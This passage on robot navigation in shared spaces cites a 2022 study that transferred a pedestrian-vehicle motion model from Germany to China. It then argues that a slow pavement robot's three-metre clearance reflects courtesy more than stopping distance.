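Places without lanes or fixed priority depend even more on such habits. In a shared space, pedestrians and drivers negotiate who goes first. *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models* (2022) applies a model of one such space in Germany to another in China. The researchers found that the two spaces required considerably different model assumptions. The layout and traffic also differed, so culture was not the only possible cause.

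Stopping distance accounts for only a small part of the safety limit for a slow robot on a pavement. A robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 1.3 metres. Once it has stopped, it is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. If demonstrators kept the robot three metres from people, most of that distance was probably courtesy. People may expect different amounts of courtesy in a hospital corridor and a busy station, so the demonstrators' own idea of politeness may matter more here than how abruptly other people move.
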